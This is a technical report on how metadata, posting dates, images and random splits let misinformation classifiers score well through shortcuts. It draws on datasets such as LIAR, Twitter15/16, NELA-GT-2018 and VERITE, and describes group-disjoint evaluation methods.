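The speaker's record in LIAR consists of five counts, for "pants on fire", "false", "barely true", "half true" and "mostly true", with no count for "true". The politician Mitt Romney's counts are 19, 32, 34, 58 and 33. The counts include the statement being predicted, so Wang tells users to subtract it.

Without subtraction, a speaker whose only statement was rated "false" has the record 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. If the editor had rated it "true", the record would be all zeros, which also identifies the label among speakers with one statement. After subtraction, all speakers with one statement have a record of zeros, which correctly carries no information because nobody had checked them before.

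Short records are common. *A Decision-Based Heterogenous Graph Attention Network for Multi-Class Fake News Detection* (2025), which still uses LIAR as its benchmark, reports 3,318 speakers, which works out to an average of fewer than four statements each. A few politicians have well over a hundred, so the typical speaker has fewer than that average.

The leak weakens as a speaker's record grows, but it does not disappear. Suppose a dataset gives all six counts and editors assigned the ratings at random. Guessing without the counts would be right 17% of the time. A program that always predicts the speaker's most frequent rating would be right every time for speakers with one statement, 58% of the time for those with two, and 46% of the time for those with four.

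Subtracting a statement's own rating from the speaker's totals can also reveal that rating. If a dataset stores one "false" total per speaker, Romney's "false" statements will have a "false" count of 31 after subtraction, while all his other statements will have 32. A random forest can learn that 31 means "false" for this speaker. The totals also include ratings given after the statement. Counting only the ratings published before each statement solves both problems.

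Two studies from 2017 reached very different results on how much the speaker's record helps. Wang used a convolutional network, which detects informative short phrases. Long, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection Through Multi-Perspective Speaker Profiles*, used an LSTM, which processes a sentence word by word.

| Inputs | Wang's accuracy (%) | Long and colleagues' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
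| None (most common label) | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Text | 27.0 | 24.5 |
| Text and party | 24.8 | 24.6 |
| Text and job title | 25.8 | 24.7 |
| Text and speaker's record | 24.1 | 36.8 |
| Text and all metadata used | 27.4 | 39.9 |

Adding the speaker's record lowered Wang's accuracy by three points but raised that of Long and colleagues by twelve. Another version of Long and colleagues' model, which also used the speaker's profile to decide which words to emphasise, reached 41.5%. They do not say whether they subtracted the current statement from the speaker's counts. Leaving it in would produce a jump of this kind, but so might a network that makes better use of the counts. Neither study tested the record without the text. The 36.8% is therefore weak evidence that a speaker's past predicts the next statement. Party and job title, which cannot leak the label in this way, added almost nothing in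 either study.

Kirilin and Strube (2018), in *Speaker2Credit*, later compiled a larger table of speakers' records from PolitiFact's public data and LIAR. It has counts for all six ratings, which users look up by the speaker's name, job, party and state. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018) reports that replacing LIAR's counts with this table improved accuracy by 21%, and that the model gave the speaker's credit more weight than the statement. The table's documentation doesn't mention removing the statement under test. If the counts include that statement, they leak its label whichever of the six ratings it received.

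Descriptions of the original counts also conflict. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* describes them as covering only the training set, which would exclude test statements. A developer can settle this by finding speakers with exactly one statement in the whole dataset and checking whether their counts match that statement's label.

### Labelling accounts as "misinformation spreaders"

Some researchers classify accounts instead of posts. A common rule labels a user a spreader if more than half of the user's posts contain false claims. Siddique, Bewong and colleagues (2026), in *SMSD*, point out that this rule also catches people who repeat a claim to debunk it. When they applied it to 24,340 Twitter users who had discussed COVID-19 claims, it labelled 8,420 as spreaders. They then used a language model to judge whether each tweet supported, denied or questioned the claim. Counting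 only the users whose tweets mostly supported false claims reduced the number of spreaders to 5,795.

Existing systems did much worse with the new labels. The F1 of an earlier system, CounterSpread, fell from 0.78 with the original labels to 0.51 with the new ones. The new labels also reduced the share of users counted as spreaders from 35% to 24%, which by itself makes a high F1 harder to reach. Siddique and colleagues' own system, which uses profiles, posting habits, social connections and conversations, fell less, from 0.84 to 0.76. The new labels also contain errors, since a program judged the stance of each tweet, but the size of the drop suggests that systems trained on the old labels partly learned to find people who talk about false claims.

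If a developer gives a post classifier the spreader label as an input, the problem from LIAR returns, because the label is based partly on the post being classified. Suppose an account has three posts in the dataset and two are false, which makes it a spreader. To predict one of the false posts fairly, the developer must leave it out of the account's record. Only one of the remaining two posts is false, which is not more than half, so the account is no longer a spreader. For an account with a single post, the spreader label and the post's label are the same.

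New accounts are another difficulty. Siddique and colleagues divided the period into ten time slots and used the original labels to measure the share of spreaders each system found in each slot. In the first slot, CounterSpread found none and their own system found 43%. From the sixth slot on, their system found over 90%. An account-based system is therefore weakest when a story breaks and unfamiliar accounts join in.

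### Results where metadata adds little

Metadata doesn't always predict the label well. In *Is Less Really More?*, Cao, Nguyen and Zafarani (2025) tested whether metadata could replace an article's text. They count both the title and the author's name as metadata, but this report treats the title as content because it states the claim. On ReCOVery, a collection of news articles about the coronavirus, a language model reached 95.6% accuracy from the full text, 82.3% from the title and 77.0% from the author's name. Always answering "true" would have scored 65% on the test articles, so the name beat that baseline by about 12 points and the full text by about 30. Cao and colleagues conclude that metadata cannot substitute for text.

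However, the full text's advantage doesn't show that the model checked any facts. ReCOVery labels articles by their source, so the model may have recognised publishers by their style, as models trained on NELA-GT-2018 do. The author's name can also reveal the publisher, but only if that author appeared in the training data.

Account and engagement data also made little visible difference in a 2025 shared task (a competition in which teams work on the same data) about tweets on the war in Ukraine. Only 1.05% of the training tweets were misinformation. *A Social Media Misinformation Detection Model Integrating Semantic and Twitter Features* (Peng, Lin and Han) combines a language model's analysis of each tweet with 24 other features, including follower, retweet and favourite counts, and reports a weighted F1 of 0.97 on the first test set. Weighted F1 averages the classes in proportion to their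 size, so it mostly reflects the 99% of tweets that are not misinformation. A program that never flagged anything would score 0.98 on data with the same proportions as the training set.

The figures for misinformation alone are more informative. Precision was 0.16 and recall 0.43, which gives an F1 of 0.23. About one in six flagged tweets was misinformation. That is much better than the roughly one in a hundred expected from flagging at random, but far worse than a reader would expect from the 0.97.

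Peng and colleagues did not run a metadata-only baseline, although their data gave them a particular reason to run one. The training files for the two classes did not contain the same fields, and the team filled the gaps with 0 or "False". If the misinformation file had lacked account age, for example, an age of 0 would have identified every tweet in it. The low scores on the validation tweets, which the team held back for tuning, suggest that no missing field identified the class so completely in those tweets. A baseline with a column marking missing values would have directly tested whether the gaps revealed the class.

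The organisers' second test set contained only text, so the team trained another model without account or engagement data. On the validation tweets, the full model's best F1 for misinformation was 0.18 before the team adjusted its decision threshold, and the text-only model's was 0.15 at best, calculated from its published precision and recall. This comparison is rough because the models also differed in size and training settings, so the small gap may not come from the metadata.

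## Testing posting time and attached images on their own

The metadata-only baseline left out posting time and images because each needs its own test. A model can infer when a post appeared from its ID number or vocabulary, even if the developer deleted the date column. An image may be the false part of a post, so a model that does well from images alone is not necessarily using a shortcut.

### How a tweet's ID number encodes its date

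A tweet's ID looks arbitrary, but since November 2010 Twitter (now X) has built the number from the time of posting. The system counts the milliseconds since a fixed starting point on 4 November 2010 and multiplies the count by 4,194,304. This leaves room in the last digits for codes that distinguish tweets from the same millisecond. Reversing the calculation gives the date:

posting time ≈ starting point + (ID ÷ 4,194,304) milliseconds.

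Twitter issued 18-digit IDs from August 2011 to May 2018. The first three digits of these IDs place a tweet within a window of less than three days, and the first two within about four weeks. An ID starting with 700, for example, belongs to a tweet from 17–20 February 2016. IDs have since grown to 19 digits, so the first three digits now cover four weeks, and an ID starting with 100 can date from either 2011 or 2018. A developer whose data spans the change should convert the IDs to dates first.

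People post true and false things every day, so the date alone should help a classifier very little. It helps a great deal, though, if the true and false posts in the dataset come from different periods. If the false posts came from 2014 fact-checks and the true ones from 2016 news feeds, a decision tree could reach 100% accuracy just by checking whether each post dates from 2015 or later. In real use, every new post would meet that condition, so the tree would label them all true.

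### Classifying tweets by the first digits of their IDs

Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021), in *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, tested posting time on its own by training a random forest on only the first two or three digits of each tweet's ID. They began with Twitter15 and Twitter16, the datasets in which Wu and Hooi later found that two engagement numbers predicted the label.

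On Twitter15, a random forest using only three digits reached a macro-F1 of 80.1%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The best published model, which used the text and a network linking tweets, words and users, had reached 91.0%. Pelrine and colleagues also trained nine language models on the text of the tweets, and the forest scored higher than six of them, including BERT at 77.5%. It classified non-rumours best, with an F1 of 98.2%, while the other three classes ranged from 69.5% to 79.7%. On Twitter16, the forest came close to the best published model's 92.4%.

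Deleting the ID does not solve the problem, because topics change over time. In Twitter15, 28 tweets mention "Clinton" and 44 mention "Trump", the surnames of the 2016 US presidential candidates, and all of them are unverified rumours or non-rumours. In Twitter16, no tweet with either name is labelled "true". A model that reads only the text can therefore use the names as a rough date and rule out some of the labels.

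The word "Steve" predicts "false" in Twitter16 because one false tweet about Steve Jobs's adoption appears 12 times word for word and five more times with small changes. A random split will put some copies in the training set and others in the test set, so a model can classify the test copies correctly by memorizing the training copies.

Pelrine and colleagues then ran the test on other datasets. WNUT-2020 labels whether tweets about COVID-19 are informative, so it is not a misinformation dataset, but it shows what a passing result looks like.

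| Macro-F1 (%) | Random guessing | First two digits | First three digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 25 | 72.1 | 80.1 |
| PolitiFact (FakeNewsNet) | 50.1 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| GossipCop (FakeNewsNet) | 49.9 | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| PHEME | 26.8 | 25.6 | 43.5 |
| CoAID (COVID-19) | 35.1 | 49.5 | 46.2 |
| WNUT-2020 | 51.4 | 34.6 | 51.4 |

On PolitiFact, the date alone closes more than half the gap between guessing and the best model's 92.8%. The best model could be using the date, but this result doesn't prove that it does. PHEME looks safe with two digits but less safe with three. Its tweets concern nine news events, so a window of a few days may identify the event, and some events produced more false rumours than others. The 34.6% on WNUT-2020 is about what a program would score by giving every tweet the same answer.

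### Drawing both classes from the same dates

False tweets are usually harder to find than true ones, so Pelrine and colleagues suggest keeping them and replacing the true tweets with others from about the same dates. If the dataset has more than two classes, its compilers would replace the tweets in every class except the false one. The developer can then rerun the digit test, which should score no better than guessing.

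This only balances the dates. If a week's false tweets concern a shooting and the new true tweets concern football, a model can still separate the classes by vocabulary. The 17 tweets about Steve Jobs would also remain, and Pelrine and colleagues expect such keyword problems to be hard to fix. The replacements need labels as good as the originals', and the compilers need access to old tweets, which has become harder to get. Thibault and colleagues could not retrieve the text of seven tweet datasets because of X's limits.

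A chronological split can show how much a model depends on period, but it leaves the lopsided collection in place.

### Date tests on 19 datasets

Thibault and colleagues applied the same idea more widely. They trained a random forest to separate true from false items using the first three digits of the tweet ID or, where a dataset gave dates, the number of days since its earliest item. They compared the macro-F1 with 50% for guessing.

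| Result of the date test | Datasets, with macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Date clearly predicts the label | BanFakeNews 98.3, Twitter16 95.9, ISOT 87.7, Twitter15 85.6, TI-CNN 78.1, Rumors 74.2, MediaEval 72.2 |
| Date predicts it moderately | ClaimsKG 62.3, FibVID 62.2, X-Fact 61.5 |
| Pass | LIAR-New 53.7, FA-KES 50.1, FakeCovid 49.9, CoAID 48.3, AntiVax 46.8, Covid-19-disinformation 46.5, CMU-MisCOV19 45.6, WICO 40.7, DeFaktS 37.4 |

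The paper is inconsistent about the middle group. Its summary table marks all three datasets as failing, but its text describes every dataset outside the top group as little better than random. Scoring 12 points above guessing is large enough to matter when competing papers differ by two or three points.

The Twitter15 and Twitter16 scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Thibault and colleagues count half the tweets in each collection as true, which suggests they merged non-rumours with true rumours. That would make the task easier on Twitter15, where the date identifies non-rumours almost perfectly. ISOT is the newswire corpus in which Verma's classifier needed only the subject headings, so it has at least two such faults.

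Some of the passes are weak evidence. About 93% of CoAID's items are true, and always answering "true" would give a macro-F1 of 48.3%, exactly the forest's score. In FakeCovid, where fewer than 1% of items are true, always answering "false" gives nearly the same score as the forest. In both cases the forest may never have chosen the rare class. Before accepting a pass on lopsided data, the developer should draw equal numbers from each class and run the test again. BanFakeNews, a Bangla news dataset, is just as lopsided, with 96% of its articles true, yet its few fake articles can be identified almost perfectly by date.

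Thibault and colleagues could run the test on only 19 of the 45 datasets they examined for quality, because the others, including LIAR, record no usable date. They urge compilers to include dates. A dataset without dates can still have the problem, since its vocabulary may reveal the period. Training the forest on the 40 most frequent words is a partial substitute. IFND, a dataset of Indian news with no usable dates, scored 82.2% on that test.

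The date tests are also too coarse to detect patterns in the hour or weekday. If false posts came from a live feed and true ones from a newsroom's daytime schedule, the hour could predict the label even if the date did not. A classifier that receives the hour needs a baseline with the hour as its only input.

### What a model can learn from an image

An attached image can predict the label in three ways, and each calls for a different test.

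The simplest cue is the presence of an image. Suppose 80% of a dataset's false posts have one and 40% of its true posts do, perhaps because the compilers took the false posts from fact-checks of photographs. If the dataset has equal numbers of true and false posts, a rule that calls posts with images false and all others true is right 70% of the time. In Fakeddit, 64% of the posts have both an image and a caption, and 61% of those count as misleading. To test whether the presence of an image matters, the developer can add a yes-or-no column for it to the metadata-only baseline and compare the scores with and without that column.

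A model may also match a post's picture to one in the training set. A developer can find copies with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when a picture is resized or recompressed. A lookup program then gives each test post the most common label among training posts with the same picture. If the lookup is highly accurate and covers most of the test set, the full classifier may be doing little more than matching pictures.

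The remaining factor is the picture's appearance, meaning its subject, style, quality, watermarks and traces of editing. An image-only baseline, a classifier that receives the picture without the text, tests this factor. The test pictures should have no copies in the training set, because otherwise the baseline also measures whether the classifier recognizes pictures it has already seen. Its results should be compared with those of a text-only baseline and a model that receives both inputs.

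### Repeated tweets in the Hurricane Sandy study

In *Faking Sandy* (2013), Gupta, Lamba and colleagues tried to separate tweets that linked to fake pictures of the 2012 hurricane, such as a shark in a flooded street, from tweets that linked to real ones. They found 10,350 tweets with fake pictures and 5,767 with real ones, then sampled the fake-picture tweets down to match the number of real ones, so that guessing would be 50% accurate.

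None of their classifiers received the pictures. The seven user features included the account's age, its followers and whether Twitter had verified it. The 18 tweet features included the tweet's length, capital letters, hashtags and retweet count.

| Accuracy (%) | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| User features | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Tweet features | 92.0 | 97.7 |
| Both | 91.5 | 96.7 |

The wording of a tweet may have predicted fake pictures better than the account did because so many of the tweets were copies. The 10,350 tweets contained only eight different fake pictures, and 86% were retweets, which repeat the original's wording and so have the same length and the same number of capitals and hashtags. The team used 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Retweets of one message would have ended up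 in both the training and test data, so a decision tree could learn that a particular combination of length and hashtags means "fake".

The account data had almost no such repetition, because 10,215 users posted the 10,350 tweets. Repeated posts could therefore produce this kind of gap even if tweets with fake pictures had no typical wording. If the tree classified every retweet correctly and did no better than chance on the remaining 14%, it would be right on 93% of the fake-picture tweets. It could do even better, because an original tweet in the test part often has retweets in the training parts.

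Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity of many tweets may explain the high accuracy. They don't report results with the retweets removed, so the size of the effect is unknown. A fairer test would keep all tweets with the same picture on the same side of the train-test split. But with eight fake pictures, even that test could not give a precise percentage.

The 53.2% result also doesn't show whether account history is useful. The user features mostly describe people who passed a picture on. Thirty users accounted for 90% of the retweets, and a classifier that used the features of those 30 accounts might have performed better.

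### Image-only models that match or beat the full classifier

*VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) ran image-only and text-only baselines on several collections. Each baseline was a small classifier trained on the output of CLIP, a model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers.

VMU-Twitter is a set of tweets with pictures, used in many studies of detection from text and images combined. Always choosing the more common label would give 57% accuracy on its test set. A model given only the text reached 74.7%, one given only the image reached 83.7%, and the best one given both reached 80.5%. The best of five published models that used both inputs reached 83.1%, slightly below the image-only model. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw in published code that some earlier studies had apparently used the test set to choose their settings. When they repeated their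 own comparison without using the test set this way, the image-only model still led, by 81.0% to 77.3%.

They trace this partly to repetition. The training set has 16,440 tweets but only 410 pictures, or about 40 tweets per picture. If tweets with the same picture mostly share a label, a model can classify most of them correctly by learning the label for that picture, so training does little to make it use the text. In one example, their model labeled a picture "true" with each of three different captions.

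The test set's 1,090 tweets use only 104 pictures. An accuracy measured on 104 independent pictures has a margin of error of about seven or eight points, so the image-only model's lead could be luck. Still, the result gives no sign that the text helped, and it doesn't establish that the image-only model relied on a shortcut. VMU-Twitter was built to test image verification and includes many edited pictures, so a model that detects the editing has found the false part of the post.

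On Fakeddit, the image-only model reached 90.1%, the text-only model 90.9%, and the model using both 95.1%. A shortcut is more likely here because the labels come from Reddit communities, and an image such as a wartime poster or a house that seems to have a face is easy to recognise as typical of one community. Papadopoulos and colleagues checked 300 random Fakeddit posts to make what they call a rough estimate of the dataset's contents. They judged that only about 14% of the posts spread misinformation through the combination of picture and caption. Another 41% were manipulated images, and 4% were false claims with a loosely related picture. Most of the rest were memes, visual jokes and other material that few people would call misinformation.

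The text can be the dominant input instead. COSMOS has 850 true pairs of image and caption from news sites and 850 misleading ones from Snopes. A text-only model had the highest score on it, 72.6%, while models trained on the same data with both inputs reached at most 66.9%. In a sample of 200 pairs, 41% were false claims with a picture that merely suited the topic. Text-only models led with only some training sets, those whose false captions came from people or from programs that swapped names in true captions. Both sources may leave patterns in the wording.

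### Using every picture and caption twice

If a dataset uses the same caption in a true item and a false one, the caption alone can't predict the label. *NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) is a large dataset built on this principle. Its pictures and captions are real and come from four news organisations. Each false pair combines a caption with a picture from another story, published at least 30 days earlier or later.

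Random mismatches would have been too easy to detect, because CLIP could pick the right picture for a caption out of five 97% of the time. The team therefore used programs to find convincing mismatches, such as a picture of the same politician at another event. They then filtered the pairs so that CLIP, given a caption with its true and false pictures, would score the true one higher only half the time.

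Luo and colleagues had good reason to avoid editing the captions. TamperedNews, an earlier dataset, contains false items made by swapping the names of people, places and events in news articles. On one of its tasks, Luo and colleagues reached 90% with a text-only model given only the names, close to the 93% of a published system that also used images. On another, the text-only model scored 96% and the published system 76%.

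Every caption in NewsCLIPpings appears once in a true pair and once in a false one. Pictures follow the same rule in only one part of the dataset, so the researchers ran an image-only baseline on all of it. This baseline scored between 50.0% and 54.7%, depending on how they had chosen the mismatches, while a model given both picture and caption scored between 60.2% and 69.4%. The difference must come mainly from comparing the two.

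Comparing a picture with its caption falls far short of verifying the pair. Five workers judged each of 200 pairs without using a search engine, and they were right 65.6% of the time on average. They accepted 96% of the true pairs but spotted only 35% of the false ones. The model scored 66.5% on the same pairs. Both were judging whether a picture plausibly fits its caption, and a well-chosen mismatched picture can seem to fit. Finding the error requires looking up where the picture came from.

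A system that searches the web can also rely on shortcuts, for example if the search results for false items look different from those for true ones. Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz (2021), in *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking of Out-of-Context Images*, checked for this on NewsCLIPpings with a model that received the search results but not the image and caption being checked. The model scored 53.4%, close to guessing.

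The mismatches in NewsCLIPpings are artificial, so a model may do well on them and badly on posts that people actually write. VERITE, the test set that Papadopoulos and colleagues built, starts instead from 338 fact-checks by Snopes and Reuters. One concerns a photograph of a collapsed railway bridge that people had linked to the 2022 war in Ukraine, although the collapse happened in Russia in June 2020. The team made up to three items from each case:

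- the photograph with its accurate caption ("true")
- the photograph with the false caption ("miscaptioned")
- the accurate caption with a similar photograph from elsewhere, in this case of a collapsed bridge in Chile ("out of context")

They also removed words such as "allegedly" and gave true and false captions the same sentence structure. Guessing would score about 33% on the resulting 1,000 pairs. Image-only models scored 33.2% to 37.5%, text-only models scored 33.1% to 43.7%, and the best model that used both inputs scored 52.1%.

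The design limits what a model can achieve with one input, but the model can still do better than guessing. The false captions appear only in the "miscaptioned" class. A text-only model that recognised all of them and answered "true" for every other caption would be right on 676 of the 1,000 pairs. An image-only model that recognised the substitute photographs could reach 66%. A text-only score above a third may therefore reflect knowledge that certain captions are false, or leftover patterns in their wording. When the team scored only the true and miscaptioned pairs, each picture still appeared twice but each caption only once, and some text-only models again did better than the models with both inputs.

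The best model, which scored 52.1% overall, recognised 71% of the true pairs and 52% of the out-of-context ones, but only 33% of the miscaptioned ones, the class that comes directly from real misinformation. It was a small classifier from 2023 with no access to evidence, so these results don't show what current systems can do.

### Newer benchmarks and AI-generated pictures

AI-generated pictures in benchmarks are another possible cue. *MERIT* (2025) tests a web-search system on MMFakeBench, a set of 11,000 image-text pairs in which some of the false claims come with real or AI-generated pictures. It cites 56.8% accuracy for people deciding whether a pair is misinformation, while vision-language models reach an F1 of 72–74%. The metrics differ, but the models appear to do better than people.

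They may know more facts. They may also treat signs of AI generation as evidence of falsehood, which would work on a benchmark where AI-generated pictures mostly accompany false claims but fail on a true report with an AI-generated illustration. An image-only baseline, scored separately on real and generated pictures, would help tell these explanations apart.

*Unveiling Modality Bias*, also from 2025, argues that nobody had yet systematically examined this kind of one-sidedness across benchmarks that combine text and images, and proposes assessing it item by item. For example, the claim that Adolf Hitler has come back to life can be refuted without a picture. An average over a whole dataset can hide differences between items. If half the items depend only on the text and half only on the image, both single-input baselines may look mediocre even though no item requires comparing the text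 with the image.

### When the image is content and when it is a shortcut

Whether an image-only score is suspicious depends on the picture's role in the claim. HarbourWatch's post about the water plant could have used a picture in any of these ways:

| Role of the picture | Example | What would settle it | Image-only score well above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture itself is fake | Someone edited the padlock onto the gate | Examining the picture or finding the original | May be real detection, if the test pictures are new |
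| The picture is real but the text misdescribes it | The gate belongs to a different plant | Finding out where and when someone took it | Probably a shortcut |
| The picture is decoration | A stock photograph of a glass of water | Checking the text | A shortcut |

In the first two cases the picture is content, because the post uses it as evidence for the claim. A classifier should receive it, but in the second case it can reach a sound verdict only by relating the picture to the text and to the picture's origin. In the third case the picture has no bearing on whether the claim is true, so the developer can remove it.

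Even when the task is to detect fake pictures, a high score may reflect where the pictures came from. If the dataset's compilers saved the fake pictures from social media and the real ones from news agencies, a model could separate them by compression or watermarks. Resaving all the pictures in one format and size removes some of these differences, but it may also remove traces of editing that a legitimate detector needs.

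Recognising a known picture can be useful too. Once fact-checkers have shown that the picture of the shark in the flooded street is fake, a platform may reasonably search for further copies. But this is matching against earlier fact-checks, and its accuracy doesn't show how well a model would judge pictures that nobody has checked. A matching picture also doesn't show what the new post claims, since people warning others about the fake will often attach the same image.

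## Splitting the data by account, publisher, event and date

Tests on single fields show what a model could learn from metadata or a picture. Changing how the data is split into training and test sets shows how much a complete classifier depends on training examples from the same account, publisher or event as the test items. The classifier and its inputs stay the same.

Suppose a dataset contains four posts by HarbourWatch, and the developer puts a random 80% of all posts in the training set. If one of the four lands in the test set, the chance that none of the other three is in the training set is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. There is therefore a 99.2% chance that the model has trained on at least one other labelled post from the account. For an account with only two posts, that chance is 80%.

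Events repeat in the same way. The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. Wu and Hooi counted 80 tweets about it, all labelled "true", and 78 of them contain his name. With the proportions they used, a random split would put about 54 of the tweets in the training set and 18 in the test set. A model could classify the test tweets by learning that "paul walker" means "true", but it would then mislabel false claims about him. Events with more than five same-label tweets make up over 70% of Twitter15 and Twitter16.

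A group-disjoint split puts all of a group's items in either the training set or the test set, so the model has to classify posts from accounts, publishers or events that do not appear in its training data.

### Building a group-disjoint split

1. Choose the group to match the intended claim. To claim that a model works on new accounts, hold out accounts. For outlets that nobody has rated, hold out publishers, and for breaking stories, hold out events.
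2. Merge groups that are really one. A publisher may run several domains, an account may have changed its name, and two event labels may cover the same story.
3. Find near-duplicates and keep each set of them on one side.
4. Assign whole groups to the training, validation and test sets. The validation set needs its own groups, because a developer who tunes on familiar ones will choose settings that reward recognition.
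5. Work out the no-information score for the new test set, since its mix of classes may have changed, and rerun the metadata-only baseline on it.
6. Repeat the division with other groups held out, and report the spread as well as the average.

The third step matters because the same text can appear in more than one group, as when many accounts post the same sentence or many outlets run the same agency report. One way to find copies is to list every run of three consecutive words in two posts, then divide the number of runs they share by the total number of distinct runs in the two posts. HarbourWatch's sentence about the water plant has 12 such runs. Putting "BREAKING" in front of it adds one, so the two versions share 12 of 13, or 92%. If another account writes that the city "has not shut" the plant and copies the rest, the two posts still share 10 of 15 runs, or 67%, although they contradict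 each other.

The developer can delete exact copies. Near-copies that differ in meaning should stay in the data, on the same side of the split, because they test whether the model responds to the words that change the meaning.

A dataset with few groups needs a different procedure. PHEME has nine events, and five of them supply 96% of the tweets that Wu and Hooi sampled from it, so the result of a single random split could vary widely depending on which events are in the test set. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) describes a leave-one-rumour-out test from earlier research, in which the developer trains on all rumours but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each rumour. All nine results for PHEME belong in the report, because their average may hide a complete failure on one rumour.

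Very large groups also distort the score. If all the Paul Walker tweets went into a Twitter15 test set of about 335 tweets, they would make up 24% of it, and that one event could change accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. The developer can limit the number of test posts per event, or calculate accuracy for each event and average the results so that every event counts equally.

Holding out both accounts and events leaves less data for training and testing. Suppose the developer assigns 80% of accounts and 80% of events to training, and which accounts post about which events is random. Then 64% of the posts have both their account and their event in training, and 4% have neither. The other 32% cannot be used for training, but they form two extra test sets, one of posts by familiar accounts about new events and one of posts by new accounts about familiar events. Comparing the model's scores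 on these sets shows whether it depends more on familiar accounts or familiar events.

### News sites the model has not seen

Zhou and colleagues split NELA-GT-2018 by publisher, with equal numbers of articles from reliable and unreliable sites. They divided the sites at random before adding each site's articles, and did this five times. They compared logistic regression on the words of article titles with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT.

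In a second experiment, they used the ordinary random split but shuffled the labels among the sites. Each site's articles still shared a label, but the label had nothing to do with reliability. A model can score well on such data only by recognising which site an article comes from.

| Accuracy (%) | Random split | Unseen sites, average of five runs | Standard deviation | Random split, shuffled site labels |
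|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.5 | 67.2 | 4.1 | 66.3 |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.2 | 70.4 | 4.3 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9 | 80.4 | 11.9 | 95.0 |

Given the full article, RoBERTa scored 95.0% on meaningless labels and 96.9% on the real ones, so recognising sites could account for nearly all of its accuracy on the real labels. The model trained on real labels may have used other cues too. It scored 80.4% on unseen sites, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned something that carried over.

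It is hard to tell how much of RoBERTa's performance carried over, because the best of the five runs exceeded 90% and the worst fell below 60%. With so few runs, the average could easily be off by 15 points, which is nearly the size of the fall. A developer who had tested only one site split might have concluded that RoBERTa generalises well or that it barely works. The title-only models varied much less, so their falls of 10 and 15 points are firmer evidence.

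The result depended on which sites were in the test set. Zhou and colleagues measured how close each test site was to the nearest training site with the same label, relative to the nearest one with the opposite label. By this measure, the sites that RoBERTa classified best were much closer to training sites with the same label than the sites it classified worst were. The measure used RoBERTa's internal representation of the articles, so some of this agreement follows from the method. Still, the finding supports their warning that newly created unreliable sites, which may differ from the old ones, could produce scores at the lower end of the range.

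Zhou and colleagues point out that a platform can block known unreliable sites with a list and use the classifier only for sites with few or no ratings. The score on unseen sites is the relevant one for that use. A service that ran the model on every article would handle both seen and unseen sites. If 70% of its articles came from seen sites, its overall accuracy would be about 92%, but a user checking an unseen site would still get the lower accuracy.

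### Events the model has not seen

Wu and Hooi used the event numbers published with Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME to keep each event entirely on one side of the split. They tested four existing models that used the pattern of replies and reposts and four existing language models. As before, guessing would be about 25% accurate.

| Accuracy (%) | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|
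| Eight models, events mixed | 74.0–89.2 | 72.7–90.2 | 58.3–69.2 |
| Eight models, unseen events | 30.5–42.8 | 28.8–44.3 | 37.3–43.4 |
| Wu and Hooi's method, unseen events | 61.8 | 64.9 | 46.3 |

The best accuracy fell from 90.2% to 44.3% on Twitter16, from 89.2% to 42.8% on Twitter15, and from 69.2% to 43.4% on PHEME. On the two older collections, the weakest models scored only a few percentage points above guessing. A small network that averaged the words of a tweet and its comments outperformed all eight models on both collections, with 48.7% accuracy on Twitter15. Rankings from the mixed split are therefore a poor guide to which model handles a new event best.

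The drop on PHEME was smaller, possibly because its compilers labelled each tweet separately. Tweets about the same event can therefore have different labels, so knowing the event is less help in predicting the label. In Twitter15 and Twitter16, every tweet took the label of its event. The keyword searches used to build those two collections also returned many tweets with identical text, which makes the problem worse.

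These drops are large enough to show that the published scores depended mainly on events the models had seen in training. They don't show which cue each model used, because holding out an event removes its names, repeated sentences and reply patterns from the training data all at once. On the same split, the random forest that received only the number of interactions and the time they spanned did as well as the best of the eight models on Twitter15 and better than all eight on Twitter16.

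### Why pooling an account's posts helped

Wu and Hooi's own method is meant to recover the lost accuracy by using information about the account that posted the tweet, which they call the publisher. It collects the account's tweets in the dataset, converts their words into numbers, and adds or averages those numbers position by position. A convolutional network then condenses the result into a description of the account's style, which the classifier combines with features of the tweet and, in some versions, the comments. The best version beat the best of the eight existing models by 19.0 points on Twitter15, 20.6 on Twitter16 and 2.9 on PHEME.

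They interpret the gain as evidence that an account's style carries over to new events. But the split separates only events, so a news account that tweeted about ten events could have seven of them in the training set and three in the test set. Most accounts in Twitter15 have tweets with only one label, so a model that recognises the account can often reuse its label from training. Pooling the text makes the account easy to recognise, because the pool for a test tweet can include the same account's training tweets.

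Wu and Hooi also trained on one Twitter collection and tested on the other. Pooling raised accuracy from 46.6% to 64.0% in one direction and from 48.0% to 60.8% in the other. They removed shared events from the training data but do not describe removing shared accounts. The compilers of both collections took tweets from verified news accounts, so this test does not rule out the same explanation.

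They give no count of the accounts that appear on both sides of the split, so the gain could come mostly from recognition, mostly from style, or from both. Scoring test tweets from familiar and unfamiliar accounts separately would help distinguish these explanations. If the gain appears only for familiar accounts, the method is using account history, which may help on a platform where the same accounts return every day but would not help with new accounts. If the gain persists for unfamiliar accounts, some features of style transfer. The small gain on PHEME is consistent with recognition, since an account's tweets there need not share a label, but the gain would also be small if PHEME had few tweets per account.

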